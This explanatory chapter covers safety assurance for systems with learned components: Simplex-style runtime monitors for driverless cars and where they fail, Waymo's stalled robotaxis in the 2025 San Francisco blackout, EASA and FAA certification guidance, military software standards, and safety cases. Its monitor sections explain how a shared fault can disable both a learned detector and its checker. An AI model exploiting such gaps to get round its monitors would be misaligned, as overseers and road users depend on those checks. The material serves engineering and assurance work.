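In practice the assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one may be correlated with doubts about the other. Suppose an assessor sees a 1 in 10 chance that the engineers misunderstood the hazard. If they did, A fails on 1 demand in 100 and B has a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, both channels are practically faultless. On average, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. But the probability that A fails on a demand and B is imperfect is actually 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times higher.

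Littlewood and Rushby reply that only causes common to both channels should link an assessor's doubts about the two. They give the probability of such a cause its own term, C, and assume that the system always fails when one is present. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates without those causes. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which raises the result in the first example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels then helps very little. If both estimates are 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁸, but the bound is still about 10⁻⁵.

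In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) are less confident that the doubts can be separated. They argue that if A fails, an assessor may conclude that the whole problem is difficult and trust B less. They also point out that tests cannot easily show perfection, because a program with a tiny failure rate passes them too. In the worst case, even an infinite run of successes would not raise the assessor's confidence that the program is perfect.

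They therefore ask only that B be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability below some small ε, and replace the bound with ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B. Their example is a reactor protection system that expects about 100 demands in its lifetime. An ε of 10⁻⁴ gives B a 99 percent chance of handling them all without failure. But with the earlier values of p_A and p_B, the bound on the system is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from ε.

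An aircraft needs control all the time, so Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a monitor that checks a continuously running channel. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where F is the main channel's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. The runway network made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect would reduce that to 10⁻⁷ per hour, plus M. To reach 10⁻⁹, that chance would have to be 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

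A monitor can also work perfectly and still do harm if it checks for the wrong thing. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The airplane had stalled and was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a measurement indicates danger better in some cases than in others, so it can be more or less reliable but not perfect. So a monitor that has to infer danger from a camera image can't be claimed to be perfect.

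### What the monitor has to see

The car's monitor needs the distance to the lorry, so something has to detect the lorry. If the learned model does this, the monitor fails whenever the model misses the lorry.

Perception Simplex, a design for driverless cars, uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A verified program groups the reflections into solid objects without trying to identify them. It is certain to find an object of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, the program is certain to find an object 70 centimetres high up to 60 metres away, but one 30 centimetres high only up to 20 metres away. By the stopping calculation above, the car could travel at about 75 km/h if it only had to stop for the larger object, and at 37 km/h if it also had to stop for the smaller one.

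This monitor treats everything in view as if it were in the car's path, and its only response is a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets it use one of the learned model's outputs, the positions of the lane markings. The monitor still brakes for an object in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

Safety standards normally bar a monitor from using unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that a monitor can use one if it neither affects obstacle detection nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies, and a car that misjudges its lane is in danger whether or not the monitor uses that output. They rule out any output that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault in it could disable both the detector and its monitor.

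In a driving simulator, they made the learned model miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times in each of two situations.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision, but it made the car almost useless when an obstacle was merely nearby. The lane information restored most of the lost usefulness. In a second simulator, the monitor also sent the obstacle's location to the learned planner, so that the planner could plan again before the monitor took over. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

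The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection alone fails. If lane detection fails too, the monitor may treat an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane and not brake. The extra risk can be large under Bansal and colleagues' formula, although they call it marginal. Suppose that both functions have failed, a missed obstacle always causes a crash unless the monitor acts, lane errors keep the monitor from acting half the time, and lane errors alone cause a crash 10 percent of the time. The chance of a crash is then 10 percent with Perception Simplex, 55 percent with Synergistic Simplex and 100 percent with no monitor.

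How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. In the first simulator, both outputs came from a single model using the same camera and lidar, so fog or glare could plausibly affect both. The tests took place in clear daylight without traffic. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car.

A detector of this kind can miss hazards that are not solid objects. It cannot interpret a police officer's signal, and a flooded street may look clear to it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. They still rely on Simplex for protection during operation, and they also want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, instead of passing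 on a guess. That helps only if the component can detect that its assumptions have failed, so the detection problem remains.

### Switching and falling back

A monitor that returns control too soon can make the car jerk. Suppose it brakes at the switching point and returns control as soon as the car is outside that point. The learned controller, which still has not detected the lorry, accelerates, and the monitor brakes again a moment later. Designers can avoid this by requiring the car to be some distance outside the switching point, perhaps 20 metres, before the learned controller regains control. The car then spends more time under the simple controller, which can do little except slow down.

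The simple controller must also be able to reach a safe state. An aircraft with an unreliable runway detector can climb away, but only while it has fuel. A human pilot who has to take over may respond badly, as happened on Air France flight 447. A car can stop within seconds, but whether that is safe depends on where it stops and how many other cars stop at the same time.

### San Francisco, December 2025

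On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in traffic lanes and intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During a large power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a sudden spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo then suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

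City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Fortune puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

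Waymo gave the state regulator a milder account. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative as saying that cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Even three instances matter, because an ambulance delay of 40 minutes can be fatal. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo apologised at the hearing. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has for each car.

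Nobody outside the company can reconstruct the backlog without those figures, but a simple model shows how suddenly one can form. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff, who each take one minute to answer a request. The staff can then answer 20 requests a minute.

| Average driving time between a car's requests | Cars stopped at any moment | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | about 8 | 1 minute |
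| 50 minutes | about 16 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | about 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | about 600 | 30 minutes |

Hardly anyone notices when requests double from the first row to the second, but when they rise another two and a half times, half the fleet stops. A digital radio link collapses in the same way. The remote staff are a shared resource, and the power cut was a common cause that made many cars need them at once. A safety analysis of one car would have found nothing wrong, because one car waiting a minute for an answer is a minor nuisance.

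In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether these stops should count as a safe state even for one car. He wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as one that still needs a human to take over. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

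The cars might also lose contact with the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. Adding remote staff would not help in that case. Each car would need a fallback it could complete alone, such as pulling into a side street, and that takes much more perception and planning than braking.

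Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should prevent many backlogs, but it does so by removing a check on the learned system's decisions. The change is an improvement if the cars judge dark intersections well. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although remote staff confirmed an unknown share of them. Waymo could also apply the Simplex rule to the whole fleet by taking cars off the road before requests exceed what the staff can answer.

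Waymo did something similar before a storm on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had still caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

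## What certifiers accept as evidence for learned components

A manufacturer seeking approval for an aircraft with a learned model on board has to show that the training data represent the conditions of use, and that good results on those data will carry over to new data. The regulator cannot ask for a failure rate derived from the model's design, or for code traced line by line to requirements.

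EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence required for learned components. The aim is for the aircraft to be no riskier than one with an equivalent conventional system. The guidance covers only models that the manufacturer freezes before approval, so it excludes networks that keep learning in flight.

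EASA also restricts what learned models may do. At first, it will accept none at development levels A and B, whatever the evidence. On a large airplane, these levels apply to software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA limits models trained on unlabelled data to level D or below. Ordinary software can be developed with less rigour when a second, different program backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for learned components.

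### A runway detector, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants to fit the runway network to small private aircraft to show pilots the runway and the correct path down to it. EASA uses a similar system from the Swiss company Daedalean as a worked example, and the FAA has studied that system in flight tests.

The manufacturer starts by declaring the operational domain, which for Daedalean's system is hard-surface runways in daylight, in weather clear enough to fly by sight. The network needs a more detailed description, including the aircraft's altitude, distance and sideways offset from the runway, and the picture's brightness and contrast. Fog is outside this domain, so the manufacturer does not have to show that the network works in fog, but the system must still detect that the aircraft has flown into fog and keep the aircraft safe. The weak point is a condition that nobody thought to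 list, such as the colour of the grass. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain, and proposes a method.

The evidence also covers the data. For Daedalean's network, people mark the four corners of the runway in every picture, and reviewers check the marks. The test pictures have to include runways that were not in the training data, because the network could otherwise do well by memorising airports. A separate group prepares the test set, and nobody marks its pictures until testing begins, so the developers cannot tune the network to them.

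The manufacturer then checks the trained network. Repeating the training on different parts of the data shows whether the result depends on a few pictures. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output, can reveal that the network relies on objects beside the runway.

Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer has to keep checking that its assumptions hold, using measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. For the runway detector, the manufacturer can compare the network's positions with those from GPS, or from a radio landing system where an airport has one, and record any disagreements.

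The last step deals with the remaining risk. If the manufacturer cannot fully explain the network or fully meet the learning requirements, it can add a monitor with a conventional backup or let the pilot switch the function off. It cannot use these measures to make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

In the worked example, EASA assumes that Daedalean's system can meet all the requirements and needs no such extra layer. That looks optimistic. The system switches off its output when a picture looks unfamiliar or its own uncertainty is high, but the three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined on a runway network caught only 48 percent of the errors.

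### From test results to a failure probability

When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA wants the manufacturer to turn test results into a cautious estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. Suppose the network guides 2,000 test approaches to new runways and gives a dangerously wrong runway position on four of them, or 0.2 percent. The true rate could be higher, so the manufacturer has to add a margin.

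| Method | Highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation from four errors in 2,000 | 0.46% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln 20 ÷ (2 × 2,000)) to the measured rate | 2.9% |

Both methods assume that the approaches are independent and resemble those in service. EASA also accepts limits calculated from the complexity of the model, but for large networks these are often too loose to be useful. A manufacturer whose limit is too loose may have to constrain the training or change the rest of the system.

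If the safety assessment allows dangerous guidance to go unnoticed once in 100,000 approaches, a rate of 0.46 percent is about 460 times the limit, so other safeguards must catch 99.8 percent of the dangerous errors. Software that tracks the runway from one picture to the next will catch some. The pilot can catch others, because Daedalean's display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, and a misplaced corner is easy to see in clear daylight. Confirming the 99.8 percent figure directly would require a test in which these safeguards caught all of nearly 1,400 dangerous errors.

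Much of the evidence is therefore about the pilot and the weather, although the component under review is a network. A pilot who has seen the display be right on 499 approaches may stop checking it on the 500th. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

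The error rates are averages, so EASA says the manufacturer also has to look for parts of the domain where errors cluster, and may have to exclude those parts. If the manufacturer relies on two components being independent, it has to check that their errors are uncorrelated. EASA concedes in a footnote that fitting machine-learning probabilities into safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

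Acceptance also depends on how severe a failure could be. EASA's example assumes that the landing system could contribute to a hazardous failure condition. On an airliner, that would normally require level B, which EASA does not yet accept for learned models, though the rules for small airplanes are more lenient. Connecting the system to an autopilot could make its failures even more severe.

### Rules in progress

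EASA has applied its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design. It has not yet adopted general rules, but it published its first proposal for them, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal contains specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work with them.

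Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular kinds of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations that may change, including those on aircraft design, drones, air traffic control and crew licensing.

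EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have:

- At Level 1, the system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts.
- At Level 2, the system can also act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, the system has full authority, and the person may be far away or absent.

The 2024 guidance stops at Level 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August, that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The runway example relied on a pilot to catch the network's errors, but at Level 3 there may be no pilot. It also relied on marked runway corners as the correct answers. Reinforcement learning has no such set of answers, so developers need another way to decide what counts as an error.

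The FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap. Like EASA, it separates models that are fixed after training from models that keep learning in use, and it plans to start with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It prefers to work within existing safety requirements and rely on industry standards for the technical detail. The roadmap contains principles and plans but, unlike EASA's guidance, no numbered objectives for manufacturers to try to meet.

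This makes a joint standard especially important in the United States. Committees of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting one for aviation products that contain machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The standard was unfinished when EASA issued its 2024 guidance, which lists the committees' work as one of the sources for later ways to comply. A shared standard would let a manufacturer prepare one set of evidence for both regulators, much as DO-178C does for ordinary software. Manufacturers would still lack any evidence that nobody knows how to produce, such as proof that a list of conditions is complete.

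### Weapons and degree of control

Civil regulators set the rigour of software development mainly by the harm a failure could do. The US military's MIL-STD-882E also considers how much control the software has. For software that could contribute to a catastrophe, the ratings work like this:

| Category | What the software can do | Criticality | What engineers must analyse, besides testing |
|---|---|---|---|
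| 1. Autonomous | Act with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Act, but with time for an independent safeguard or a person to step in | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Act only with someone else's confirmation or behind several independent safeguards | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Supply information that people do not depend on to avoid an accident | 3 | Requirements and architecture |

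Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) studied learned functions for the US Navy's weapon-safety office in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They conclude that the required code analysis probably could not be completed for a learned function in category 1 or 2, and they recommend giving the function less control so that it falls into category 3.

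Their example is a pair of robots that carry hazardous packages to a specific person. The robots navigate by GPS until they are close, then a neural network takes over and searches camera and infrared images for the recipient. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. They call the network a "seeker", and the system closely resembles a guided weapon.

Moving to category 3 helps but does not solve the problem, because engineers still have to analyse the design. One question listed in the study is what that analysis means when even the developer barely understands how the network works. A single independent monitor also might not be enough to reach category 3, since a learned controller with one safeguard arguably belongs in category 2, which requires the same analysis as category 1.

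Nagy and Sivapragasam found no guidance in 2021 on safety analysis of learned functions. In 2025 the Pentagon published a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, but testing is only part of what the ratings require.

Autonomous weapons also come under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, most recently reissued in January 2023. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to one. They must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and retest it after changes.

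The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link must not choose new targets for itself, just as losing contact does not authorise a nuclear attack.

Unlike the nuclear rules, the directive sets no numerical limit. The word "minimise" leaves officials to decide what level is low enough. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews when there is an urgent military need. An official who approves such a weapon has to judge test results that may be of little use in predicting how it will handle new enemy tactics.

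### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Test results, data records and monitoring plans do not add up to a conclusion by themselves. Someone has to explain why they are enough. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. For the runway detector, part of it might read:

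- **Claim:** dangerous guidance goes unnoticed on fewer than one approach in 100,000.
- **Argument:** the network is dangerously wrong on at most 0.46 percent of approaches, and the tracking software and the pilot together catch at least 99.8 percent of those errors.
- **Evidence:** 2,000 test approaches, and simulator trials with pilots.

The argument's obvious weak point is that pilots may look for errors during a trial but not in service. Boeing's assumption about pilots and MCAS had a similar weakness.

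UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires the manufacturer to make a safety case, but does not prescribe a technology, a number of test miles or a maximum accident rate. It lists many hazards and past mistakes, and the manufacturer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor checks the result. The manufacturer must also choose measurements that would show if a claim stopped being true in service. For example, a robotaxi company that claims remote staff will answer every request within a minute would track the waiting times, and the assessor could ask what happens when every traffic light in a district goes dark.

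Lee and colleagues give several reasons why such arguments are harder to make for modern AI. Developers often discover what a large model can do only after training it. When they have no agreed correct answers to test against, they argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, but those may never have been certified either. If a product depends on another company's language model, that company can change the model after approval, a problem that a frozen runway network avoids.

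Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects more generally that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The safety case may then only justify a decision managers have already made.

A safety case can badly underestimate a hazard, as one did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's recent safety case had rated fuel leaks in that area as improbable, although the fleet had been having about 40 fuel leaks a year. In a 2009 review for the British government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They left about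 40 percent of the hazards open, and an independent adviser failed to check their work properly.

Supporters of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. Haddon-Cave, for example, could find the entry on fuel leaks and compare it with the maintenance records. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming the aircraft was safe.

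Both sides have a point, but the reply depends on someone challenging the claim before an accident. Nobody did for the Nimrod, even though the claim was in writing and records contradicting it already existed. For a learned model, such records may not exist until someone looks for the failure, so a reviewer who only reads the document will miss more. The assessors in Ladkin and Littlewood's example did better because they tested the developer's claim themselves by switching on a GPS jammer.
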